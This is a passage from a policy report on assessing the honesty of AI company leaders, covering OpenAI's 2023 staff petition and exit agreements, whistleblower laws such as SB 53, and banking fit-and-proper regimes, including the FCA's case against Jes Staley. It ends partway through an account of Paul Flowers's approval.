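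Some employees later described social pressure to sign the letter. Wccftech relayed a Business Insider report whose sources said that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff and that some colleagues had felt pressured to sign. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who didn't sign, also described pressure. He agreed that the directors should go but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner said that staff were afraid to oppose Altman because he had retaliated against critics before. The show asked Altman to comment on her criticisms.

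But many employees may have signed because they trusted Altman. They had watched the company succeed under him, and they complained in their letter that the directors had given no evidence against him. They also wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", according to PYMNTS. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offers another explanation, that most staff preferred working at a conventional start-up to working at the cautious nonprofit the board was trying to protect. One person could easily have had all of these motives.

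Employees could sign the letter without saying whether Altman told the truth. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although they had given the board much of its evidence against him. Only 23 people did not sign, so if 50 employees had each caught Altman in a lie, at least 27 of them would still have signed. Most of the 770 employees probably had few direct dealings with him, and hardly any could have known what he told the board.

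The petition is good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, given the choices they had that weekend. It is weak evidence about his honesty because they had strong reasons to sign whether or not he was honest. A mass refusal to sign would have been more informative, because people who refused could have lost money and their standing with Altman if he returned.

### Agreements not to criticise

Former employees no longer depend on the leader for promotion, but a company can still buy their silence. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing staff from criticising the company for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

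OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. Its termination letter required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep equity that had already vested. Anyone who wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI therefore risked losing pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

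Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then published company documents, including a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the senior executive whose advice was at issue in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave the company broad power to take that equity back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know.

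Altman's signature proves that he had the opportunity to know, but chief executives sign long legal documents they have not read, so it does not prove that his denial was a lie. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. An assessor would want to know whether anyone told Altman then, and whether he had ever discussed using equity to discourage criticism. If he didn't know, his company threatened its former staff for years without his noticing, which is still a failure of judgment or oversight.

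OpenAI withdrew the terms within days. It told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could reveal that they had signed. An assessor should therefore not treat the silence of people who left either company before mid-2024 as a sign that they had nothing to report.

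### Whether the law protects a report about a leader

Suppose an employee learns that the chief executive told the board a model had passed an internal safety review that never took place. The model is harmless, and no law required the review or banned the false statement. The table shows whether the employee could report this safely.

| Channel | Status in late 2026 | Protection for this employee |
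|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None that is clear |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill | None, even if it passed as written |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force, and extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules |
| Company policies | Vary by company | Possible, but the company enforces them |

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places further duties on large developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can safely report a violation of the act to the authorities. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework, and materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework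 had promised the missing review, skipping it would have been illegal and the employee would have been protected for reporting it. It is less clear whether a false statement made privately to the company's directors would count as a violation.

When nobody has broken a law, SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious incidents, and only if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It therefore does not protect an employee who reports a lie about a harmless model. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, generally have no protection under the act. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes some of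 these limits to late amendments.

The act's most useful feature for assessing leaders is its requirement that large developers provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must send the reports and its responses to officers and directors at least every quarter, except to any officer or director accused in a report. A complaint about a chief executive would therefore reach the board without the chief executive seeing it. But the people who run the channel may still work for the chief executive, and the law doesn't require an outside investigation.

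Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. SB 53 helps employees in such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat to a large developer.

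The federal bill is broader. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would cover contractors and former employees, and would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against people who make protected reports. However, it would not explicitly protect their equity, and it could leave out researchers at independent organisations such as METR. The case of the harmless model would fall outside this law too, because the false statement broke no federal law and concealed no danger.

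Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill was still unfinished in October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's version with a Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections but would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze could weaken SB 53, depending on the final wording.

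An older federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It could cover the employee if the chief executive had told investors the same false story. The law matters more now that SpaceX and Anthropic are listed.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It covers reports of conduct that breaks certain EU laws or defeats their purpose, which leaves a little room to report conduct that is technically legal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee could argue that deceiving the board about a safety review defeats the purpose of those duties, but the argument would be weak if the model was harmless. It is also uncertain how much the directive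 would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

Company policies can go further than any of these laws, because a company is free to invite reports about any kind of dishonesty. OpenAI's board set up an anonymous reporting line after the 2023 crisis, and the company published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. That month Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a route to the board if the report concerned the official in charge of the policy. Misleading the directors would not necessarily breach that policy. A company can also change its own rules, and if it ignores them, an employee who relied on them may have no legal remedy.

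### What bank supervisors hear

Bank supervisors invite reports about governance, including whether a bank's leaders are suitable. The European Central Bank counted 592 reports relevant to banking supervision in its first overview of whistleblowing reports, the *Annual Report on whistleblowing activities in the SSM in 2025*. Where it could identify the kind of breach alleged, 63% of reports concerned internal governance, most commonly risk management and controls or the bank's management, including doubts about whether managers were fit and proper. Only 2% concerned capital requirements.

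These are allegations, and the ECB does not say how many were true. It notes that some reports contained too little evidence to act on. Of the actions supervisors took, 82% were investigations, 16% were supervisory measures and 2% were enforcement or sanctions proceedings. About half the reports came through anonymous online tools, and 55% came from people who appeared to have no inside information.

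About 40% of the reports concerned the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. That is roughly two reports a year for each of its 112 banking groups, perhaps one of them from an insider. If insiders reported on frontier developers at a similar rate, an AI regulator would get a handful of inside reports a year. It could investigate each one, but there would be too few to compare leaders by counting complaints.

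### Asking staff directly

A board can ask staff about a leader instead of waiting for a whistleblower. Once a year, an outside firm could survey everyone who has worked directly with the chief executive and send the anonymous results straight to the independent directors. The petition showed how little general support reveals, so the survey should ask about events:

- In the past year, did the chief executive tell you something about testing, security or legal advice that you later learned was untrue?
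- Did the chief executive give you and someone else conflicting accounts of the same matter?
- Did the board or the public receive an account that left out something important you knew?

Anyone who answers yes would say whether they saw the event or heard about it from a colleague, and which document could confirm it. With these details, OpenAI's directors would have known in 2023 how much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati. The firm should ask the same questions about other senior executives, so the board can tell whether the chief executive's results are unusual.

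Anonymity makes people more candid. In a 1994 study by David Antonioni, staff who had to give their names rated their managers more favourably than those who stayed anonymous. But even without names, a chief executive who reads about a meeting of three people can easily guess who described it. The directors should therefore keep written answers to themselves and use them to find documents they can ask for without exposing anyone, but they must still give the chief executive a chance to reply.

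Grudges and misunderstandings are a bigger problem when few people take part. Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff (2000) analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers and found that over half of the variation reflected the individual rater's habits. Asking about specific events should reduce this effect but won't remove it.

Suppose each person surveyed has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest leader and a 25% chance of reporting a dishonest one. These invented figures illustrate how the result depends on the number of people surveyed and the number of accusations required.

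| People surveyed | Accusations needed for a flag | Dishonest leaders flagged | Honest leaders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 99.7% | 64% |
| 20 | 3 | 91% | 8% |
| 8 | 1 | 90% | 34% |
| 8 | 2 | 63% | 6% |

If a board surveys 20 people and flags a leader only when at least three accuse them, it will catch most dishonest leaders and rarely flag an honest one. If one leader in ten is dishonest, about 57% of flagged leaders would be dishonest. With only eight people, the board has to accept either many false alarms or many missed cases, so the survey should include more than the chief executive's direct reports.

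The calculation assumes that people make accusations independently. After a round of layoffs, many employees may have the same grudge, and a rumour can produce several accusations from one mistake. Shared interests can also keep people quiet, for example just before a share sale. The count should therefore determine only how urgently the directors investigate. A single accusation supported by a document deserves investigation even if everyone else surveyed admires the leader, because a chief executive may have lied to only one person.

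The results also need to go to directors whom the leader cannot remove. Anthropic has some, elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but SpaceX has none.

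## How fit-and-proper tests work in banking

The bank supervisors who apply fit-and-proper tests in Britain and the European Union don't owe their jobs to the chief executives they assess. They can also reassess an appointee if new facts emerge.

### An appointment in the euro area

Suppose a large bank in the euro area picks a new chief executive. The European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether the candidate is suitable. The ECB's *What is fit and proper supervision?* (2016) describes the process:

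1. The bank checks the candidate. It has the main responsibility for choosing suitable people and for making sure that they stay suitable.
2. It sends a file to its national supervisor, normally including a questionnaire, a CV and the bank's own assessment.
3. The national supervisor and two ECB teams, one of which already supervises the bank, examine the file together. They may ask for more information or interview the candidate.
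4. If they are inclined to object, they explain their concerns to the bank and the candidate, who have a right to reply.
5. The ECB approves the candidate, approves with an ancillary measure attached, or refuses.

An ancillary measure is a condition, obligation or recommendation that deals with a particular weakness. The ECB may tell a candidate to take a training course or give up an outside post, or tell the bank to report on a pending lawsuit. These measures suit fixable problems, such as a gap in knowledge or a lack of time. Training can't make a dishonest person honest, so a supervisor with serious doubts about a candidate's honesty has to resolve them or reject the candidate.

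The public rarely sees refusals, partly because the ECB doesn't publish its decisions. The ECB also expects to refuse few people, since banks know the criteria in advance. A bank or candidate may also withdraw the application once it becomes clear that the supervisor's concerns will remain.

European guidelines allow four months for an assessment. In some countries the bank must apply before the candidate starts work, while in others it notifies the supervisor afterwards. If the supervisor then finds a problem, it has to remove someone who is already running the bank.

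An approval covers one job at one bank, so a chief executive who moves to a competitor goes through the process again. A director can also lose approval later. Under *Fit and proper* (2026), a July notice from the ECB, banks must immediately report any new fact that could materially affect a director's suitability. Examples include a criminal investigation, a new business relationship, a larger debt to the bank and anything affecting the person's honesty or integrity. The bank should include its own view of the matter if it has one. However, the bank can only report facts it learns about, and the director may be the only person who knows them.

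### What supervisors look for

The ECB applies five criteria.

| Criterion | What the supervisor asks |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, skills and experience | Can the candidate do this particular job? |
| Reputation | Is there a criminal record, a history of tax or administrative irregularities, or a pending legal case? |
| Conflicts of interest and independence of mind | Could outside interests or pressure distort the candidate's decisions? |
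| Time commitment | Does the candidate have enough time for the role? |
| Collective suitability | What does the candidate add to the board as a whole? |

Supervisors assess honesty as part of reputation. Under the EU's 2021 guidelines, candidates are presumed honest and of good repute unless there is objective evidence to the contrary or a well-founded reason for doubt. Supervisors therefore look for records of past dishonesty and do not try to measure honesty itself. Someone who has lied for years without leaving a record or prompting a complaint will pass.

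Fit-and-proper tests have no separate criterion for judgment. The experience criterion partly covers it, although a banker with 30 years of experience can still have poor judgment. Independence of mind is a closer match, because the guidelines describe it as including the courage to challenge colleagues and the ability to resist groupthink. Supervisors can learn little about either quality from a CV, so they have to rely on the interview or on evidence of what the candidate did in an earlier dispute.

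The UK uses three criteria, which the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) lists as:

- honesty, integrity and reputation
- competence and capability
- financial soundness

Financial soundness concerns the candidate's own finances, such as whether they have unpaid court debts or have been bankrupt. A person in financial trouble may be easier to corrupt, and poor judgment may have caused the trouble.

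### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

Two British regulators supervise large banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether they are financially safe. Since 2016 both have used the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the financial crisis so that senior bankers would answer personally for what went wrong in their areas.

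A bank needs the regulator's approval before it gives anyone a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank's reports on its own risks turn out to be false, the regulator can look up whose job it was to get them right. Nobody outside a frontier AI developer can look up who was responsible for a misleading report on one of its models.

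Some staff below the senior managers could still do serious harm, such as traders who take large risks. The bank itself must certify each year that they are fit and proper. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports complaints from banks that this requires thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate has become a formality.

Conduct rules require most bank employees to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers must also disclose anything of which a regulator "would reasonably expect notice", even if no one has asked. A chief executive can therefore break the rules by staying silent about a serious problem, even without lying.

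A bank that hires a senior manager must also ask past employers for a regulatory reference, which covers matters such as disciplinary findings. People can try to escape a finding by resigning before an investigation ends. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) includes new guidance that the former employer should consider mentioning the unfinished investigation. The employer needs reasonable grounds for believing that the misconduct happened, and it doesn't have to pass on information that nobody has properly verified. An employer that never investigated has nothing to report. Two respondents objected that such disclosures could break employment law. The PRA answered that firms must still meet their other legal duties, which gives a cautious employer a reason to say nothing.

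The FCA's most severe power over an individual's career is the prohibition order, which can bar someone from one kind of role or from all regulated work. When deciding whether to impose one, the FCA considers the three criteria as well as the rules the person broke, their disciplinary history and the danger they pose to consumers and to confidence in the financial system.

### Who has to prove what

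Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper. The bank and the candidate therefore have to supply enough evidence to show this, and gaps count against them.

When the FCA seeks to prohibit someone, the burden of proof moves to the FCA. It must show that the alleged misconduct more likely than not happened, which is the ordinary civil standard. An improbable allegation may need better evidence, but the tribunal noted that a serious allegation isn't necessarily improbable.

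Regulators can act on weaker evidence before an appointment than after it. Suppose a foreign authority once investigated a banker and won't release its file. If the banker is applying for a job, the FCA can ask for an explanation and refuse approval if the answer doesn't satisfy it. Once the banker has the job, the FCA has to prove misconduct, and it can't use a file it hasn't seen to do so.

People who face a ban or a fine can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears the evidence afresh and may consider material that the FCA never saw. The tribunal can set the fine itself, but it must leave a ban in place if a reasonable regulator could have imposed it on the facts the tribunal has found. Otherwise it sends the ban back to the FCA to reconsider.

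### Jes Staley's letter

Jes Staley was chief executive of Barclays from December 2015 until he resigned in autumn 2021. He had spent most of his career at the American bank JPMorgan, where he met Jeffrey Epstein, a client of its private bank, in about 2000. Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution. American authorities arrested him for sex trafficking in July 2019, and he died in prison the next month. The FCA's case against Staley was about what he allowed Barclays to tell the regulator about his relationship with Epstein. The FCA never alleged that Staley took part in Epstein's crimes or knew of them.

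On 15 August 2019 Jonathan Davidson, a senior FCA official, spoke by phone to Nigel Higgins, the chairman of Barclays. Press reports had linked the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, to Jeffrey Epstein, and Davidson wanted to know how the bank had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in their relationship. The call lasted less than seven minutes, and Davidson did not follow it up with a written question.

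Robert Hoyt, Barclays' chief lawyer, drafted the reply from talking points that he and colleagues had prepared with Staley for a meeting at Bowdoin College, where Staley was a trustee. In an early draft, Hoyt wrote that Staley had met Epstein only occasionally since Epstein's release from prison. When Higgins read a draft to Davidson over the phone on 4 October, Davidson asked whether Barclays could say that the two men were not close. Hoyt removed the sentence about occasional meetings and wrote instead that they were not close.

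On 6 October Hoyt sent Staley the new draft and asked him to confirm that it was "fair and accurate". Staley questioned the new wording on the phone the next day. Hoyt said it seemed right to him, given what Staley had told him, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley approved the letter and suggested one change, to the tense of a verb in another sentence.

Higgins sent the letter on 8 October 2019. Two statements in it were misleading:

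- Staley had confirmed that he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein.
- Staley's last contact with Epstein was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015".

The FCA accepted the letter and made no further enquiries. A month later, JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found relevant documents while responding to American investigators, and the FCA used its legal powers to obtain the emails between the two men.

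### What the emails showed

Staley and Epstein exchanged more than 1,200 emails between 2008 and 2012, in which Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends (FCA, 2025). He sent messages of support while Epstein was in prison, consulted him about his own pay, and shared confidential details of JPMorgan's business. The tribunal considered sharing these details the most obvious sign of closeness, because people share such secrets only with those they trust completely.

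The second statement was also wrong. While Barclays was recruiting Staley in 2015, he kept Epstein informed. They emailed until 25 October and spoke by phone around 29 October, the day after Barclays announced the appointment and about a month before Staley started work. They also exchanged messages through a member of Staley's family until February 2017.

An October 2015 email suggests that Staley had decided early on how to describe the friendship. After a newspaper began asking about it, he told Epstein that he would keep things simple and say he had known him as a client. Barclays then told its board that the relationship was not close. The tribunal found that Staley had given the bank that impression and had not corrected it.

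Staley denied that the letter was misleading. He argued that Barclays was answering only whether he had known of or taken part in Epstein's crimes, and that nobody had meant the letter to define the relationship. He hadn't drafted it, Barclays knew that the two men had been "professionally close", and its chief lawyer thought the wording fair. He also claimed that "contact" meant meeting in person. On that reading the second statement was defensible, because the last meeting the tribunal could establish was in April 2015.

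Staley's strongest evidence about the emails came from Higgins, who testified that Staley wrote affectionately to many people. The tribunal compared his emails to Epstein with warm ones he had sent to others, and found nothing comparable in those. It also rejected his distinction between professional and personal closeness, because the denial in the letter covered close relationships of any kind. Under cross-examination, Staley accepted that "contact" included emails and calls, and that he "misspoke" when he said the relationship was not close.

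### Recklessness

The FCA did not have to prove that Staley set out to deceive it. In UK financial regulation a person can lack integrity through recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. The tribunal therefore asked three questions:

1. Did Staley know that the letter was inaccurate when he approved it?
2. Was he aware that it might mislead the FCA?
3. Was it unreasonable to take that risk?

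Staley's lawyer conceded that if the answer to the second question was yes, the answer to the third was too. The tribunal could consider how obvious the risk would have been to a professional in Staley's position and infer that he had seen it. Someone who honestly misses a risk through inexperience or poor training is not reckless, even if a better-qualified colleague would have noticed it. They may still have breached the separate duties to be open and to disclose, because a lack of reasonable care can be enough to breach them.

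The tribunal ruled against Staley on 26 June 2025. According to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the FCA, it found that he had known the letter was inaccurate and had recklessly misled the regulator. It also called his conduct a serious failure of judgement. The FCA says Staley had a clear motive for playing down the friendship and, when he described it to Barclays, no reason to expect the emails to surface. The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025) reports that the tribunal also found he had shown no remorse.

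The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), dated 23 July, fined him £1,107,306.92 and banned him from senior management and other influential roles in regulated financial firms. The FCA had originally proposed a fine of about £1.8 million. The tribunal reduced it because Barclays had since decided to withhold deferred shares that he might otherwise have received, not because the tribunal thought better of his conduct.

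The FCA and the PRA had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job and his approval. A supervisor who treated every breach as proof of bad character would have removed him then, with no evidence that he was dishonest.

### Why documents decided the case

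Knowing Staley personally did not help his colleagues detect the problem. Higgins and Hoyt worked with him and asked him about Epstein. Crawford Gillies, a senior non-executive director, questioned him separately, reported hearing nothing that suggested a lack of integrity, and advised that the full board did not need to know. All three men relied on Staley's own account, and the FCA relied on theirs, so checks that appeared independent all depended on Staley's word.

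JPMorgan held the emails, and Staley could not edit them. The tribunal distrusted parts of his testimony mainly because they conflicted with the emails, his sworn evidence in American proceedings or his own witness statements. It could reach its findings without a theory of his personality because it had a dated statement, proof that he had read and approved it, and records of what he knew at the time.

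Those records were decisive because Staley owed the regulator a duty of candour. It had asked about his fitness for the job and was entitled to a full and accurate answer, although he might have described Epstein to a stranger as a business contact without penalty. The tribunal held that the system of oversight depends on regulators being able to rely on what senior managers tell them.

The FCA made the case harder by keeping poor records. The tribunal called the FCA's note of the August call "clearly inadequate" and found it extraordinary that officials had expected the bank's letter to serve as the record. Davidson defended his approach by saying Barclays was responsible for setting out what it had done. But he never put his question in writing, and an email to Higgins would have prevented most of the argument Staley could still make in 2025 about what Davidson had asked.

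Staley also complained about his first FCA interview, for which officials had shown him only 15 of the emails. His lawyer said the officials had waited two hours before asking him to explain the relationship, to put him at a disadvantage. The tribunal found the selection reasonable, since Staley did not need 1,200 emails to remember whether he and Epstein had been close. He could also have added to his answers after reading the transcript.

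The regulator succeeded in this case, but it was lucky, because the matter would probably have ended with the letter if JPMorgan had not come forward. The ban came almost six years after the letter, and Staley ran Barclays for the first two of those years.

### The UK rules since April 2026

The British government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Many are small. For example, criminal record checks can now be up to six months old instead of three, and a senior manager who moves within the same group no longer needs a new one.

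The change to temporary appointments matters more. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, someone without approval can fill the post. The bank used to have 12 weeks to get a permanent arrangement approved. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and the regulators can then take up to three months to decide, so an unapproved person could run a bank for nearly six months. To reduce this risk, the PRA now applies the senior managers' conduct rules to these stand-ins.

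Banks also have up to six months to send regulators an updated statement of responsibilities after a significant change. They must still keep the document up to date, so an investigator should be able to find out later who was in charge of what.

The PRA has extended the regime to people who control a bank through their shares and have significant influence over its daily management. They already needed approval as owners. They now also need approval as senior managers, and the conduct rules apply to them. An owner who runs a bank from outside its board must therefore answer for the results. Founders with special shares have this kind of control at some AI companies.

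Decisions have become faster. The PRA cut its median time for senior manager cases from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. According to the latest quarterly figures, published in April (FCA, 2026), the FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months and the PRA decided 98%. The government plans to cut the legal limit from three months to two. Faster decisions help honest candidates with simple histories, but they leave less time to wait for a foreign regulator's file.

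Larger changes need an act of Parliament, which the government said in April it would introduce when parliamentary time allowed. The Treasury wants to:

- remove the annual certification of less senior staff from the statute and let the regulators design a replacement
- let regulators decide that, for some senior roles, a bank can make its own assessment and simply notify them of the appointment
- let banks apply for an approval with conditions or a time limit

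British regulators can already attach conditions to an approval, much as the ECB attaches ancillary measures, but they must issue formal warning and decision notices to do so. These notices carry a stigma, so regulators rarely use the power. If banks could request conditions themselves, a regulator with a limited concern would have a practical alternative to approving or refusing outright.

The plan to replace some approvals with notifications is riskier. Most respondents to the government's consultation supported it, but a minority warned that banks might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from their parent companies, and that an objective outside check would be lost. Regulators could still intervene after an appointment and could require particular banks to keep seeking approval. But the change would shift the burden of proof for those roles, because the regulator has to prove that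 someone already in the job is unfit.

### The EU revision

The EU is moving towards earlier checks on the leaders of its largest banks. Its sixth Capital Requirements Directive (Directive 2024/1619; A&O Shearman, *ESMA and EBA consult on revised suitability assessment guidelines*, 2026) contains new rules for assessing them. Member states had until January 2026 to put most of the directive into national law.

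Two EU agencies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority, consulted on the details between February and May 2026. According to the EBA (2026), their draft guidelines cover applications that large banks would submit before a person starts, in countries where supervisors have until now assessed people afterwards. Supervisors would also have to assess chief financial officers and the heads of control functions, such as risk management and compliance. They are the people best placed to notice if a chief executive is hiding something, so their independence is part of the check on that executive.

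The EBA also drafted a standard minimum content for the questionnaire, the CV and the bank's internal assessment. Each country currently has its own form, and supervisors in one country may ask a question that those in another don't. A common questionnaire would make candidates' answers easier to compare. It would also give supervisors written, dated statements from every candidate that they could later check against the evidence, as the FCA did with Staley's letter.

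The revised guidelines will replace the 2021 version when they come into force. In its notice of 31 July 2026, the ECB still referred banks to the 2021 guidelines and to its own 2021 guide.

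## Whether fit-and-proper tests keep out unsuitable leaders

To find out whether fit-and-proper tests work, researchers have followed people whom supervisors approved despite having doubts about them. The most direct test would be to appoint some of the rejected candidates and see how they did, but no supervisor would allow that.

### Bank profits after a doubtful appointment

van Breemen, Faella and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the SSM’s fitness and propriety work for banks’ performance*, examined 15,537 people appointed to the boards of European banks. The ECB and national supervisors, known together as the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), had assessed them all between 2014 and 2023.

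The researchers grouped appointees by whether supervisors had found no concerns, non-severe concerns or severe concerns about them. They classed a concern as severe if it had led supervisors to attach an ancillary measure to the approval. They then looked at each bank's later return on assets, which is its profit divided by the value of its loans and other assets.

Van Breemen and colleagues found that banks earned lower returns after appointing people whose assessments had raised concerns. Non-severe concerns made no difference once the researchers accounted for severe ones separately. Concerns about experience and conflicts of interest accounted for most of the effect. The researchers do not name reputation, the criterion that covers honesty, as one of the main causes. This doesn't show that a bad reputation is harmless, because supervisors seldom approve candidates with serious evidence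 of dishonesty against them, and the data probably contain few such people.

Appointees who received a legally binding measure did not reduce their banks' returns, while those who received only a recommendation tended to. This complicates the link with severity, because if severity were the whole explanation, binding measures should go with the worst results. The researchers suggest that binding measures fix the problem quickly. A director must obey an ECB order to give up a conflicting post, but may ignore a recommendation to do so. This explanation is plausible, but supervisors did not assign measures at random, and national laws differ in what they allow, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between countries.

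Cause and effect could also run the other way. A bank heading for trouble may struggle to recruit experienced directors, and its profits would then fall whomever it appointed. Banks also took less risk after appointing someone whose assessment had raised concerns, probably because supervisors were watching them more closely. Lower risk usually means lower profit, but returns fell even after the researchers allowed for this.

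The researchers were evaluating their own institution's work, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the ECB doesn't publish its decisions. The study also couldn't include the people the test exists to stop, those who were refused or withdrew, because they never joined the bank and have no results to measure. The study therefore gives some evidence that supervisors' doubts are informative about borderline candidates, but it can't show how many unsuitable people passed without raising any doubts.

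Profit is also a poor measure of honesty, because a dishonest chief executive can inflate reported profits for years and would look like a good appointment in this study until someone discovered the fraud.

### How many candidates fail

Banks tend to withdraw candidates before the ECB can refuse them. According to the ECB, they did so 30 times in 2025, about 1.8% of the 1,672 cases that large banks submitted. Supervisors had concerns in about 41% of assessments, most often about time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest, but they attached formal provisions to far fewer decisions.

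| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases submitted by large banks | 1,557 | 1,672 |
| Share of decisions with ancillary provisions | 14.5% | 9.15% |
| Conditions | 55 | 27 |
| Obligations | 151 | 122 |
| Recommendations | 20 | 4 |

The fall in recommendations is consistent with the ECB's new policy of using binding measures wherever the law allows. Only about a quarter of the 2025 cases concerned executives, while two-thirds concerned the directors who supervise them, so these figures mostly reflect how the ECB treats those directors.

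Older British figures come from Clive Adamson, then the FCA's director of supervision, in evidence to MPs for the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2014). He said that about one in ten applicants for influential roles withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and one in five over the next three years, an increase he attributed to a tougher process. He also said that virtually everyone the regulator was inclined to refuse withdrew first, but that those who withdrew were not necessarily unsuitable. The ECB's 30 cases include only those in which it had material concerns, so the British rate doesn't prove that British regulators were stricter.

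A low failure rate has at least three possible explanations. Banks may avoid proposing unsuitable candidates because they know the criteria in advance. They may also drop weak candidates after an informal word from the supervisor, before filing an application that would be counted. Or the supervisor may be approving people it should have rejected.

The number of withdrawals is not enough to distinguish between these. Suppose 2% of the 1,672 candidates in 2025 were unfit for any such job, which is about 33 people. If all 30 who withdrew were among them, the test caught 90% of the unfit candidates. If 5% were unfit, or about 84 people, the same 30 withdrawals would mean it caught only 36%. A supervisor could find out which is closer to the truth by investigating a random sample of approved people much more thoroughly and counting how many it should have rejected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used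 similar reasoning when they estimated hidden fraud from the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients.

When a candidate withdraws, the supervisor avoids a legal challenge and the candidate avoids a formal finding. A dishonest candidate can then apply for a job in another industry with nothing on the public record. Withdrawal also means that an honest candidate who leaves because of a mistaken suspicion never gets the chance to disprove it.

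Refusal rates are even harder to compare between countries, because in some of them most appointments don't need the regulator's approval. In the United States, a bank normally has to give federal regulators advance notice of a new director or senior executive only if it is in trouble. Regulators can remove someone later, but they generally have to show that the person committed misconduct, that it caused harm or brought personal gain, and that it involved either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Australia has long required banks to assess their own senior people against standards that the regulator sets. Under either system, an unsuitable person could take over a healthy bank without appearing in a count of refusals.

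### The approval of Paul Flowers

Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with almost no banking experience, chaired Britain's Co-operative Bank from April 2010 to June 2013. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013. That November, Flowers told MPs that the bank had £3 billion in assets when he left, according to Channel 4 (2013), but the actual figure was nearly £48 billion.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, approved Flowers as an ordinary director in 2009, after an interview with two fairly junior officials. When the bank proposed to make Flowers its chairman, Adamson, who then worked at the FSA, read the officials' note and decided to meet Flowers personally, which the rules did not require.

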